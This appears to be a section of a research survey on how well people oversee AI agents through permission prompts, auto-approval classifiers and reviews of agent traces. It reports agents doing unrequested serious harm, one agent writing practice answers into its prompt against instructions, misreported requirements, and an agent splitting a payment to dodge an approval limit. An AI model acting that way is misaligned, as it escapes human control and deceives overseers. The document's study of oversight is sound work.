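The model can write a script that calls several tools in a row instead of calling them one at a time. The harness runs the script in a sandbox, passes each call to the right server, and returns only the script's final output to the model.

The MCP guidance gives the example of finding all error messages from the past hour and filing a ticket for each distinct one. In simplified form, the script might be:

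```
errors = search_logs(level="error", since="1 hour")
for e in distinct(errors):
    create_ticket(title=e.message)
print("Filed", count, "tickets")
```

If the model called the tools directly, thousands of log entries could enter its context. In the guidance's example, direct calls use more than 100,000 tokens, while the script uses about 200 and its output about 15.

A user can read these four lines in a few seconds and still not know what they will do, because the number of tickets and the text of each one depend on the logs. With direct calls, the user could see every title in a permission prompt before the agent filed the ticket, but here the titles don't exist until the script is running.

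The guidance therefore recommends that harnesses apply the same confirmation rules to calls inside a script as to direct calls, even when the user has approved the script. To avoid a prompt for each ticket, the harness may ask the user to approve a whole category of calls, such as creating tickets during this run, and check each call against that approval. This would prevent the script from deleting a ticket, but it could still create 4,000 tickets.

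Claude Code supports *mods*, which are extensions that can call tools themselves. Since 9 November 2026, these calls have raised no permission prompt, even where the user's own rules require one. Rules that forbid a call outright still apply. Claude can also write mods, and in some modes they turn on without the user being asked.

After a script has run, the log entries and ticket titles may be hard to find. They were never in the model's context, so a log assembled from requests and replies doesn't contain them. The harness handled every call, so it would have a record of them if it logs tool usage, as recommended. If it keeps no record, an auditor would have to look for traces in the ticket system.

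If the script stops with an error after filing 30 of 50 tickets, those 30 stay filed. The guidance makes the model responsible for reporting them, but the model receives only what the script returned, which may not include how many tickets it filed.

### Sub-agents

A sub-agent typically returns only a final answer to the agent that started it. If it reports that all tests passed, the main agent has no more evidence for this than the user does. The evidence is in the sub-agent's log, if the harness keeps one.

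Sub-agents have often been harder to follow on screen than the main agent. Claude Code puts their detailed output behind Ctrl+O, and Cherny acknowledged that it needed work. Since 3 February 2026, a sub-agent's result has included the number of tool uses, the tokens and the time taken, which show the resources it used but little else. Until November, the main view showed nothing if the review classifier gave no answer about a sub-agent's tool call, but Claude Code now displays a notice. It also lists finished sub-agents so that the user can reopen them, even after a restart.

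Permission requests can come too early to be informative. From 27 January 2026, agents that run in the background asked for tool permissions before they started. A prompt at that point can name the tools but not their arguments, which don't exist yet. The user might allow file deletion without knowing which files the agent will delete.

### Reasoning

A model may write out its reasoning before it answers or calls a tool. Some users relied on this text to catch mistakes early. One wrote in the Hacker News discussion that the model would often write that it had to look at several things and then not do so. While he could read the reasoning, he could interrupt the model and send it back.

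According to its release notes, Anthropic has since turned off reasoning summaries by default in interactive sessions. In another Hacker News post, bcherny wrote that most people don't look at the reasoning and that leaving out the summaries makes Claude Code faster. He added that the model reasons as before and that users can turn the summaries back on in the settings.

Users who want to see summaries of the agent's reasoning have to turn them on before the run. When they are off, Claude Code saves time by not producing them, so there is presumably nothing to recover if the user wants to know the next day why the agent ran a script such as `tidy.sh`. File names, however, stay in the log whether or not the screen shows them.

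The encrypted reasoning that Codex stores does stay in the log, but only OpenAI can read it.

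## How often do people stop a dangerous tool call when asked to approve it?

Two experiments from August 2026 measured how often people refuse a dangerous tool call when shown a permission prompt. In the larger one, Anthropic found that people usually approve the call. Anthropic then made *auto mode* the default on most Claude Code plans. In this mode, a review classifier, a model that allows or blocks tool calls, handles most approvals instead of the user.

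### One dangerous command per tester

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the experiment, in which a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm, because only the text on the screen had changed. Anthropic compared the testers' answers with the classifier's decisions on the same commands.

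The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 (89%). The classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and testers refused only 6 that the classifier allowed.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Adding human review to the classifier would have helped very little in this experiment. Testers caught 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, about 5%, which would have raised the total caught from 937 to 943. They did better on the commands that the classifier blocked, catching about 15%, presumably because some commands were harder for both to recognise.

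Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result because it sells Claude Code. In the same post, it promotes auto mode by claiming that its users on business plans complete about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a program). The post doesn't include the dangerous commands, so readers can't judge how obvious they were or whether they resembled the cases Anthropic had used to tune the classifier.

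It is also unclear who the testers were. The post calls them "professional testers", but the caption of its chart calls them "paid developers". A developer might recognise a destructive command that someone else would not. Willison (2026) reproduces the caption in a blog post also called *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. He accepted that constant approval requests don't lead to safe behaviour, but pointed out that the classifier had still missed 11%. He wanted independent confirmation mainly for a different claim in the post, about how well the classifier resists malicious instructions hidden in what the agent reads.

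The test environment probably lowered the testers' score, because people read more carefully when their own files are at risk. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 115 software practitioners. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 82.2% were more willing to grant a request in a controlled or isolated environment, which is where the testers were. The testers may have been more careful because they knew someone was evaluating them, but they had no reason to think the evaluation was about safety.

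Human reviewers did much better in the second experiment. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had people supervise a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which overreached, meaning the agent did more than it should have. Participants who decided on each action as it came up approved 96 of the 238 overreaching actions they saw. They refused the other 60% or so, more than four times the rate in Anthropic's experiment.

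Eighteen actions are too few to cause much fatigue. More than a third of them were bad, and someone who has already caught two bad actions will look closely at the next one. Anthropic's testers saw a single dangerous command among routine ones, which is closer to ordinary work. Yan's group was also small (238 actions at seven each is 34 people). Still, the difference between 14% and 60% is too large for a team to assume that either figure applies to it.

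### Fatigue and the length of a session

Anthropic's testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. The testers' decline is a more reliable finding than their overall refusal rate of 13.6%. Low stakes can explain why they approved so many dangerous commands throughout, but not why they refused fewer later, because the stakes were equally low at the start and the end.

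The most likely cause is *approval fatigue*, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) describes as people no longer paying close attention to what they approve after many approvals. Another possibility is that testers who click without reading get through more prompts, so more of them reach the fiftieth. Placing the dangerous command at a random position would help to separate these explanations, but Anthropic doesn't report whether it did so.

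This kind of fatigue existed long before AI agents. Psychologists call a weakening response to a repeated stimulus *habituation*, and Salerno and colleagues summarise research that found it in people who repeatedly see security warnings. Earlier studies of Android permission requests reported that users paid limited attention to them and understood them poorly. Other studies found that people respond differently depending on how browser warnings and security dialogs are presented, so a low refusal rate is partly a result of the design.

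Security staff who monitor computer networks have a similar problem. In a 2023 survey by the security company Vectra, teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day and ignored 67% of them, according to *Confirmation Fatigue and the Protocol Gap in Agentic AI Oversight* (Ou, 2026). Ou's post is a second-hand source and partly the work of a language model, so the figures are only a rough indication.

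In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 33.6% of developers said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. Others may have too, without noticing or admitting it. One developer said he sometimes bypassed the prompts altogether because "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

However, fatigue within the session accounts for only a small part of the testers' failures. If they had refused 17% of the commands throughout, they would have stopped about 179 instead of 143, which is only 36 of the 910 they approved. Most testers approved the command even when they had seen few prompts. They may have brought a habit of approving prompts from other work, or not cared about a test environment, or not understood the command. Anthropic's data can't separate these explanations, and they call for different remedies. Fewer prompts would help with the habit, for example, but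 not with a command that the user can't interpret.

The fall also doesn't show that long contexts make reviewers worse. The history grows with the number of prompts, so a tester at the fiftieth prompt had answered more prompts and also had a longer history to read. They didn't need that history, because the command was clearly dangerous by itself. To measure the effect of context length, an experimenter would have to keep the number of prompts the same, vary the length of the history, and use calls whose danger depends on something in that history, like the call to `./tidy.sh` in the earlier example.

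Neither experiment tested this harder case in a long run, but there is some evidence that it causes damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports about agents and damage to users' files. In 31 of them, the approval prompt was uninformative because it showed the command but not its effect on the files. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine but can run any code that has been put in the script. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (Wang et al., 2026) reviewed 21 products and found that most of their approval prompts are a raw command on one line. Some contain only the question "Allow this action?", so the user has to guess what the action is.

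### What a 97% approval rate shows

Anthropic reports that people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in ordinary use, up from 93% in March. It takes the high rate as a sign that many users click without reading, but acknowledges that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands.

If dangerous calls are rare, the approval rate doesn't show whether users stop them. Suppose that 1 call in 1,000 is dangerous. A perfect reviewer who refuses only dangerous calls would approve 99.9% of prompts, and someone who never reads them would approve 100%. Actual users refuse 3%, or 30 calls in 1,000, so most of those refusals must be about something else, such as an agent working on the wrong file. Experiments were necessary to find out whether users also refuse the dangerous call.

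The fall in refusals from 7% to 3% since March is also hard to interpret. Users may be paying less attention, or the model may be proposing fewer bad calls. The group that still sees prompts may have changed too, because some users switched to auto mode over that period.

Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so the same people do object when they are reviewing a plan instead of a tool call. The plan stage is a good time to object because work hasn't started and users can compare the plan with what they wanted. But a user may reject a sensible plan because they prefer another approach, so the 39% measures disagreement, not how many dangerous plans users catch. Some plan review designs, covered in a later section, let users change a plan instead of rejecting it.

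In Salerno and colleagues' survey, which allowed more than one answer, 47.7% of respondents said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. About three-quarters said they check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully than others. If that is accurate, an average over all prompts understates how carefully people check the riskier ones. But Anthropic's testers mostly approved a clearly dangerous command, so either they behaved differently from the respondents or people overestimate how carefully they read.

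### Users who switch the prompts off

A refusal rate covers only the prompts that appear, and many Claude Code users have written *allow-rules*, which let certain commands run without a prompt. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written one for shell commands, and the share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks.

Many of these rules cover much more than they seem to. The rule `Bash(python:*)` allows every command that begins with `python`. A user might add it to run a harmless report script, but Python can also delete files:

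```
python report.py
python -c "import shutil; shutil.rmtree('reports')"
```

The second command deletes the `reports` folder, and the rule allows both. Anthropic considers rules like this practically equivalent to allowing everything. It reports that 5% allow any shell command outright and another 43% have rules for interpreters such as Python, but it doesn't make clear which group these percentages describe. If they are shares of all users, nearly everyone who has written an allow-rule has written one that allows almost anything, but if they are shares of only the users with an allow-rule, about half have.

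Users can also bypass all prompts at once. A quarter of interactive sessions start with prompts bypassed, and 62% of users have either done this at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. Of the 290 reports of file damage, 80 involved actions that the user had let the agent approve automatically, more than twice as many as involved an uninformative prompt. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* says users allow automatic approval because they could otherwise face hundreds of prompts in a session.

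Experienced users switch the prompts off more often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published in February, compared Claude Code users with different amounts of experience. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time, and those with around 750 sessions did so more than 40% of the time. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among users with about ten sessions to around 9% among experienced ones. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

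Anthropic interprets this as experienced users switching from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in when something goes wrong. The news site The Decoder, in *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, took the same figures to mean that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Interruptions nearly doubled, but more than 90% of turns still ran without one. Anthropic notes that experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction.

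Users seem to interrupt mostly to steer the agent. The most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Preventing a dangerous action isn't among the five most common reasons, although some of the corrections may have prevented one. Claude itself classified the reasons in a sample of 500,000 interruptions.

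Interrupting a call is also more limited than refusing it, because the user has to notice the problem before the call finishes. That can work for a long search through the wrong files, but a deletion is usually over before anyone could press a key.

### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action, both from 0 to 10. Deleting rows from a production database, which holds the live data a company's service depends on, was one example of a severity of 7.

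Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action of severity 7 or more that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of sessions with auto mode. Anthropic found a gap at every severity level it tested.

The percentages depend on how many sessions the safety systems flag in each mode, which Anthropic doesn't report. In the following invented case, the two methods are equally safe and all the harmful sessions are among those flagged:

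| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Sessions with serious unintended harm | 24 | 24 |
| Flagged sessions | 381 | 1,000 |
| Harmful share of flagged sessions | 6.3% | 2.4% |

The safety systems may well flag sessions differently in auto mode. If they also flag sessions in which the classifier has just blocked something, auto mode gains many flagged sessions in which no harm occurred, which lowers the percentage of its flagged sessions that involved harm.

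Auto mode was also still optional in May and June, so the users who turned it on may have had different projects or been more experienced. The comparison may instead understate auto mode's advantage, because auto mode allows longer runs, which give an agent more opportunities to do damage. Settling this would require randomly assigning users to the two modes.

Even without the comparison, the 6.3% shows that agents did serious damage nobody had asked for in sessions where users were supposed to approve their actions, if the model's grades are roughly right. Some of those users may have approved the harmful call, and others may have had an allow-rule that kept the prompt from appearing.

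### The cost of one catch

Even a poor check can be worthwhile if it is cheap. The cost of catching one dangerous call by manual approval depends on the time per prompt, the share of calls that are dangerous, and the share of those that the reviewer refuses:

```
hours per catch  =  seconds per prompt / (3,600 × share dangerous × catch rate)
```

Suppose again that 1 call in 1,000 is dangerous, and that the user spends 10 seconds on each prompt. At an average reading speed, that is enough time to read about 40 words, so the user can read the command but not the history behind it. Reviewing 1,000 prompts takes 2.8 hours, and they contain one dangerous call, which the user may still approve.

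| Catch rate | Prompts per catch | Hours per catch | Dangerous calls approved per catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,000 | 2.8 | 0 |
| 60% (Yan's participants) | 1,700 | 4.6 | 0.7 |
| 17% (early in a session) | 5,900 | 16 | 4.9 |
| 13.6% (all testers) | 7,400 | 20 | 6.4 |
| 5% (after 50 prompts) | 20,000 | 56 | 19 |

According to Anthropic, Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. At the testers' average rate, a person would have to answer prompts for that entire time to stop one dangerous call. A developer who sees 100 prompts a day would stop one about every 15 working weeks and approve six other dangerous calls in that time.

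The assumed share of dangerous calls affects the results most. If it were 1 in 10,000, all the times in the table would be ten times longer. Someone who clicks without reading would take less than the assumed 10 seconds per prompt. At two seconds per prompt, a 13.6% catch rate would mean only four hours of review per catch, though such a user would probably catch less.

A reviewer who spends a full minute on each prompt and stops 60% of dangerous calls needs about 28 hours to stop one, which is longer than the average tester needs. But this reviewer approves only two dangerous calls for every three they stop, while the average tester approves about 19 for every three.

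Asking about fewer calls could save far more time. In its February study, Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the tool calls it sampled from outside developers' agents appeared irreversible. If a harness asked only about irreversible calls, and these included every dangerous call, a user would see 8 prompts per 1,000 calls. Catching one dangerous call would then take about ten minutes, even if users still stopped only 13.6% of them. Users might also read the prompts more carefully if they saw so few.

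That assumes the harness can recognise irreversible calls, and `./tidy.sh` doesn't look like one. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulated approvers who became more likely to approve each time they were prompted. The best approval policy depended on the assumed strength of this fatigue, and fewer prompts helped only when the remaining ones were those that mattered. In the same simulation, when the policy had no limit on total payments, the agent made a large payment without any prompt by splitting it into small ones.

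### The user as approver

If users approve nearly everything, an agent that asks for permission may be almost as autonomous as one that doesn't. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels of autonomy by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. When the user is an approver, the agent makes its own plan and turns to the user only when it is stuck or needs a password or approval for a consequential action. An observer can read the activity log and use an emergency off-switch, but has no other influence.

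They ask how designers could prevent "meaningless rubber stamping" by approvers who have stopped paying attention. They also suggest that an agent with its own goals could exploit this by gradually getting an inattentive user to approve riskier actions.

Feng and colleagues' argument that approval can come close to full autonomy concerns how AI companies' safety frameworks assess risk, a narrower subject than permission prompts. Companies often use these frameworks to assess whether a model can complete a risky task by itself, such as earning its own revenue. An agent at the observer level might succeed where one at the approver level fails, and so appear more dangerous. But Feng and colleagues argue that the two carry similar risks if a user could get the second agent to succeed with a simple approval.

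Ou extends this to every permission prompt and concludes that, because of fatigue, requiring approval for each call is no more secure than requiring none. Feng and colleagues, by contrast, say an agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, however capable it is. This describes the design reasonably well, but if the user is inattentive, the agent behaves much like one at the highest level of autonomy.

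The experiments give a rough estimate of how much harm still occurs when users are asked to approve tool calls. If a user stops 13.6% of dangerous calls, 86.4% of the harm that would occur without prompts still occurs. That share is about 95% after 50 prompts, which is close to Ou's conclusion, and would be about 40% with reviewers like Yan's.

In February, Anthropic advised policymakers not to require human approval of every action, because this would slow people down without necessarily making agents safer. The evidence mostly supports this, although the advice also suits a company that wants its agents to run for longer. Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production systems. In March it described auto mode as "arguably a regression" for people who already approve every action carefully. Neither experiment measured how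 many dangerous calls such people catch.

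## Can people find an agent's mistakes in the record afterwards?

A user reviewing a finished task is under less time pressure than one facing a permission prompt, and can compare the result with the record of the agent's steps. In several small studies from 2026, people still missed a third to a half of the agent's wrong answers, even with displays that researchers had designed to help them.

### Wrong results that users accepted

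*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three Microsoft Research studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. All three used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. Its trace contains the planned steps, a description of every action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots. Users can edit the plan or take over the browser.

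In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. The agent had to put a Hawaiian pizza in a restaurant's online cart, list every tuna appetizer on a recipe site, and work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Participants could correct the agent or try again, but the final result was still wrong in 1 of 9 completed attempts at the pizza order, 5 of 10 at the recipe list and 10 of 12 at the aquarium calculation.

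The one wrong pizza order came from a participant who had added garlic puffs and fries. According to a line in the log, three items were now in the cart. The participant read and believed this line, but the cart in the browser held only two. The participant could have found the mistake by looking at the cart, but not by reading the log more carefully.

The aquarium errors were harder to notice. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated one. Three participants noticed, but none got the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price. Only two participants noticed this assumption, one because the agent mentioned it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

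Several participants checked only the final answer, or opened the trace only when the answer looked unlikely. An estimated ticket price looks plausible, so these users had no reason to investigate. Others noticed a problem but accepted the answer. One saw that the agent was not on the aquarium's official website and said this "kinda defeats the point", but still trusted the result.

It wasn't always clear what counted as an error. One participant received five of the six relevant recipes and thought that was probably good enough. The aquarium charged different prices on different days, and of the three participants who noticed, one wanted the average, one the maximum and one the weekend price. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues accepted the agent's default choices unless a participant had specified something else, so a stricter count would include more errors. The figures also describe the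 user and agent together, and don't show how many errors users caught and corrected.

### Three ways to summarise a run

Participants in the first study had found the trace long and repetitive, so the second study tested three shorter displays. Eight of its twelve participants had also been in the first. They imagined returning to a finished task and decided whether the agent's answer was correct. All three displays linked to screenshots with the relevant parts highlighted, and the full trace was always available.

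The *flowchart* showed the agent's main actions as boxes, connected in order. The *citation* display was a short text that justified the answer and described how the agent reached it, with underlined phrases that opened the screenshots. The *specification* had a checklist of requirements for a correct answer and a list of assumptions the agent had made. For a train ticket on a Friday, one requirement would be that the agent searched only for Friday trains. For a museum membership, one assumption might be that the family brings no guests.

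The counts in this table follow from the published percentages.

| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time on a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 | 7.1 minutes |
| Citation | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 | 4.9 minutes |
| Specification | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 | 9.0 minutes |

The scores for the flowchart and the specification differ by only six judgements. Each display also had its own three tasks, so the specification's tasks may have been easier. The participants' explanations are more informative than the scores.

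People who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process seemed reasonable. One thought they could have followed a similar process themselves, and another found it logical that the agent went to the website and then to its directory of people. This is a form of *overreliance*, which means accepting an AI system's output when one should reject it. An agent can go to the right website, open the right directory and copy the wrong entry, and a flowchart of that run has the same boxes as a flowchart of a correct one.

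The presence of evidence also reassured people. One participant accepted a wrong answer because the display contained the kind of information they would have used themselves. When several screenshots supported one point, some participants didn't look at them all.

The specification drew participants' attention to the result, but some lost track of how the agent had reached it. Participants went back to the full trace eight times with the specification, four times with the flowchart and twice with the citation display. One participant described the context as "very torn apart". Another ranked the specification first because it showed what the agent couldn't find, whereas the other two displays suggested unjustified confidence.

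On average, participants ranked Magentic-UI's original full trace last for general preference but first for help with checking an answer.

### Faster, but with no more errors found

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the specification and the full trace in a new interface. Clicking a requirement scrolled the trace to the relevant text and screenshot. A green check mark meant the agent had met the requirement, a red X meant something contradicted it, and a yellow question mark meant the agent hadn't found enough information. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the ordinary trace and four with the new interface. Half the answers were wrong, and participants had about five minutes per answer.

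The study expresses its results as *Hedges' g*, which measures the difference between two averages relative to how much individual results vary. For two separate groups of results, the calculation is approximately:

```
d  =  (average with new display − average with old) / standard deviation
g  =  d × (1 − 3 / (4·df − 1))
```

The standard deviation describes how far individual results typically lie from their average. The second line corrects for small samples' tendency to exaggerate an effect, and df is the number of results minus two. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one, whether positive or negative.

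When participants correctly identified a wrong answer, they took an average of 229.6 seconds with the new interface, about 41 seconds less than the 270.8 they took with the old trace. The standard deviation was about 61.7 seconds, so Cohen's d is −41.2 / 61.7 = −0.67. Correcting for the small sample of 26 judgements (df = 24, correction factor 0.968) gives a Hedges' g of −0.65.

This estimate has a 95% confidence interval (the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data) of −1.54 to 0.12, so there may have been no effect. Across all answers, including those participants misjudged, the new interface saved only 12 seconds (g = −0.29).

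Accuracy rose from 72.9% to 77.1% (g = 0.18), or from 35 to 37 correct judgements out of 48. The study doesn't report these counts, but they can be calculated from its published averages. Confidence is on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Agent's answer | Participant's judgement | Old trace: number | Old trace: confidence | New interface: number | New interface: confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | 13 | 3.54 | 13 | 4.23 |
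| Wrong | Correct | 11 | 3.64 | 11 | 4.82 |
| Correct | Wrong | 2 | 1.50 | 0 | – |
| Correct | Correct | 22 | 5.05 | 24 | 4.71 |

Participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. The whole gain in accuracy came from two correct answers that participants had rejected with very low confidence when using the old trace.

More worryingly, participants who missed an error were 1.18 points more confident with the new interface (g = 0.85, interval 0.01 to 1.88). With the old trace, people were much less sure of the wrong answers they accepted (3.64) than of the correct ones (5.05), so their doubt was a useful warning. With the new interface, they were about equally sure of both.

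The green check marks may explain part of this. The researchers prepared them by hand from the agent's own account of the run, so a requirement received a check mark even if the agent had falsely reported meeting it. One participant concluded that the result was correct because the steps, requirements and assumptions all made sense. Another predicted that they would check only some of the requirements because there were so many, but would still be glad to have the list. Participants often checked what was easy to verify, such as the arithmetic, and missed an error elsewhere.

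Many participants also redid the task in their own browser, which may have reduced the difference between the displays. Several said they wouldn't make that effort in everyday life, especially when little was at stake.

### Checking on live web pages

A screenshot of a results page can't show whether a cheaper item was further down. Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026), in *HANSEL*, instead let the reviewer use the pages themselves. Their system, HANSEL, works as follows:

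1. It converts the agent's log into a standard list of steps, each with what the agent observed, its reasoning, its action and the web address.
2. It groups consecutive steps at the same address into one page visit.
3. A language model selects the visits that the answer relied on, and the exact text or settings that mattered on each.
4. HANSEL opens those pages in a built-in browser and repeats the agent's clicks, searches and filters, so that each page returns to the state in which the agent used it. It highlights the selected parts in red.

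In one example, the user wants the cheapest student apartment in Detroit, but the agent searches in Highland Park, a different city. The reviewer can see the highlighted location, change it to Detroit and get new results with the student filter and price order still in place.

To test the selection, two researchers went through 96 runs and marked the pages needed to verify each answer. They marked 211 of 497 page visits. HANSEL selected 227, a reduction of 54.3%. About 182 of these were among the 211, which gives a *precision* of 80.2% (the share of selected pages that were needed) and a *recall* of 86.3% (the share of needed pages that HANSEL selected). The F1 score combines the two:

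```
F1  =  2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)  =  0.831
```

HANSEL therefore left out about 29 needed pages, and a reviewer wouldn't know they were missing. The model also sometimes treated the agent's reasoning as text on the page. The researchers judged 86 of the 532 highlights it proposed invalid.

Fourteen people then did eight tasks each, four with HANSEL and four with an ordinary chat display with links to the sources. Both displays included the agent's list of steps. Half of the agent's answers were wrong, and participants had to submit the correct answer, not just reject a wrong one.

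When participants succeeded, they took an average of 130 seconds with HANSEL and 168 with the chat display. They also reported less effort with HANSEL. They never left the interface in half of the successful trials with HANSEL, but they left it in 40 of the 42 with the chat display, often to repeat the agent's work in a separate browser.

Accuracy was 82.1% with HANSEL and 75.0% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. When the agent was wrong, participants submitted the correct answer in 19 of 28 trials (67.9%) with HANSEL and 17 of 28 (60.7%) without it.

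Average confidence rose from 4.82 to 6.05 out of 7, a much larger change than in accuracy. The Microsoft study found the same pattern with a different display. Some HANSEL users checked only that the agent had taken the expected actions, not whether it had carried them out correctly.

HANSEL can make it obvious when an agent has answered without evidence from a web page. When an agent answered a question about a wheelchair-accessible bar from "domain knowledge", there were no pages to display. But HANSEL is designed to leave out searches that the agent abandoned. If the agent gave up too early on a website that had the right answer, the reviewer would have to find that in the list of steps.

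### Looking up facts in a trace

The most favourable results come from Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026), in *AgentGUI*, who built a display for people running several agents at once. AgentGUI shows each agent as a worker at a desk in a pixel-art office. Opening a desk gives several views of the same run:

- an activity feed that separates reasoning, tool calls and results visually
- a timeline of how long the agent spent on each part
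- a console with commands and their output
- a debugging view with the tokens used by each request
- a list of the files in the agent's folder, with previews

The user can also redirect the agent, or leave that to an automated manager.

Eight people used AgentGUI and an existing dashboard to answer questions about four agent runs, each lasting 19 to 40 minutes. In two runs, the agent trained a model to classify medical images, and in the other two it tried to improve a prompt for answering medical questions. Each participant answered 14 or 15 questions about one run in each display. The questions covered the agent's overall activity, its use of time, the files it produced, its commands and any problems in the run.

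Participants took an average of 90 seconds per question with AgentGUI and 145 with the dashboard. They answered 93% of questions correctly with AgentGUI and 80% with the dashboard. AgentGUI shortened answer times most on questions about files (by 74 seconds) and time (by 59 seconds), for which it has dedicated views. In the dashboard, participants had to work out durations from the times on individual messages.

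One participant scored 50% with the dashboard. Without that score, the dashboard's average would have been about 84%, so the improvement in accuracy depends partly on one person. The quiz also told participants where in the display to look. Zhao and colleagues did this to avoid measuring who already knew the interface, but reviewers normally have to find the information themselves.

In one of the four runs, the agent made a serious mistake by writing the answers to its practice questions into the prompt, which its instructions prohibited. It scored 100% on the practice questions and 42% on the real test. The study measured how well people answered questions about such runs. It did not test whether they would have noticed the mistake without a question to guide them.

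### Why the results differ

Readers who are asked a specific question about a trace know what to look for. In the earlier example of `tidy.sh`, anyone could answer "Which folder did the agent enter in the settings at step 47?" by going to step 47. Someone who is asked only whether the run went well would have to suspect the settings before knowing to check them.

Someone looking for a fact can stop once they find it, but a reviewer who finds no error can't tell from the trace whether the run was correct or they looked in the wrong place. The reviewer therefore stops when the run seems good enough, and a better display can make them stop sooner without revealing any more errors.

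| | Zhao and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, third study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 8 | 14 | 12 |
| Task | answer questions about a run | submit the correct answer | judge the agent's answer |
| Average time in seconds | 145 → 90 | 168 → 130 (successes only) | 233 → 221 |
| Accuracy | 80% → 93% | 75% → 82% | 73% → 77% |
| Accuracy when the agent was wrong | not measured | 61% → 68% | 54% → 54% |

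Accuracy improved much less in the two studies where people had to find errors than in the study where they looked up facts. The type of task is the most likely explanation, but the displays, agents and participants also differed. An experimenter could test this by showing two groups the same runs in the same display, and asking one group specific questions and the other only whether anything went wrong.

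Samples this small give imprecise estimates. In the third Microsoft study, participants caught 13 of 24 errors, which would be compatible with a true rate from about 35% to 72% if each judgement were independent. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because each participant judged two wrong answers with each display. The study also doesn't prove that the new interface has no effect on accuracy. If the true effect were 0.18, a study would probably need hundreds of participants to detect it reliably.

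The participants may also have been better reviewers than most users. Those in the Microsoft studies worked for a technology company and had used agents before. Those who tested HANSEL knew that a researcher was watching and that they had to submit a correct answer. In every study where people judged finished answers, at least half of the answers were wrong, so people who suspected a mistake were right more often than they would be with a more reliable agent.

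The runs were also fairly easy to review. Those that Zhang and colleagues analysed averaged 12 steps and five page visits, compared with more than 80 steps for the coding sessions described earlier. A web task with a single right answer is also easier to judge than a change to a large program.

### Every step or a summary?

Participants in the Microsoft studies found the full trace overwhelming, and one said it was hard to go back after missing a point. But a summary short enough to read comfortably left out the details that contained the errors.

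Similarly, the compaction summary of the `tidy.sh` run mentioned that the agent had updated the settings, but not that it had changed the folder from `temp` to `reports`.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues recommend keeping the full record and giving the reviewer a short list of places to start reading it. Adding detail to every summary would only make the summaries longer. For `tidy.sh`, the requirement "deletes files only from `temp`" could link directly to the settings change. But the list has to include the right requirement, and wrongly checking it off as met could do more harm than having no list.

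Assumptions may be easier to report correctly, because the display only has to show what the agent chose and the user decides whether it was a good choice. "Assumed that you are not a Washington resident" is useful even if the agent has no information about where the user lives. Participants liked the lists of assumptions, and some used them to find errors. They also wanted to see what the agent hadn't done, such as sources it never opened. One participant could check individual facts but not whether the agent's search had been complete.

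Both research groups also suggest *cognitive forcing functions*, which make people think before they accept an answer. For example, a display could require the user to inspect a certain piece of evidence first. Neither group tested one with its display. Such checks would have to be few, or users might click through them as they do with permission prompts.

### Finding the decisions a user should check

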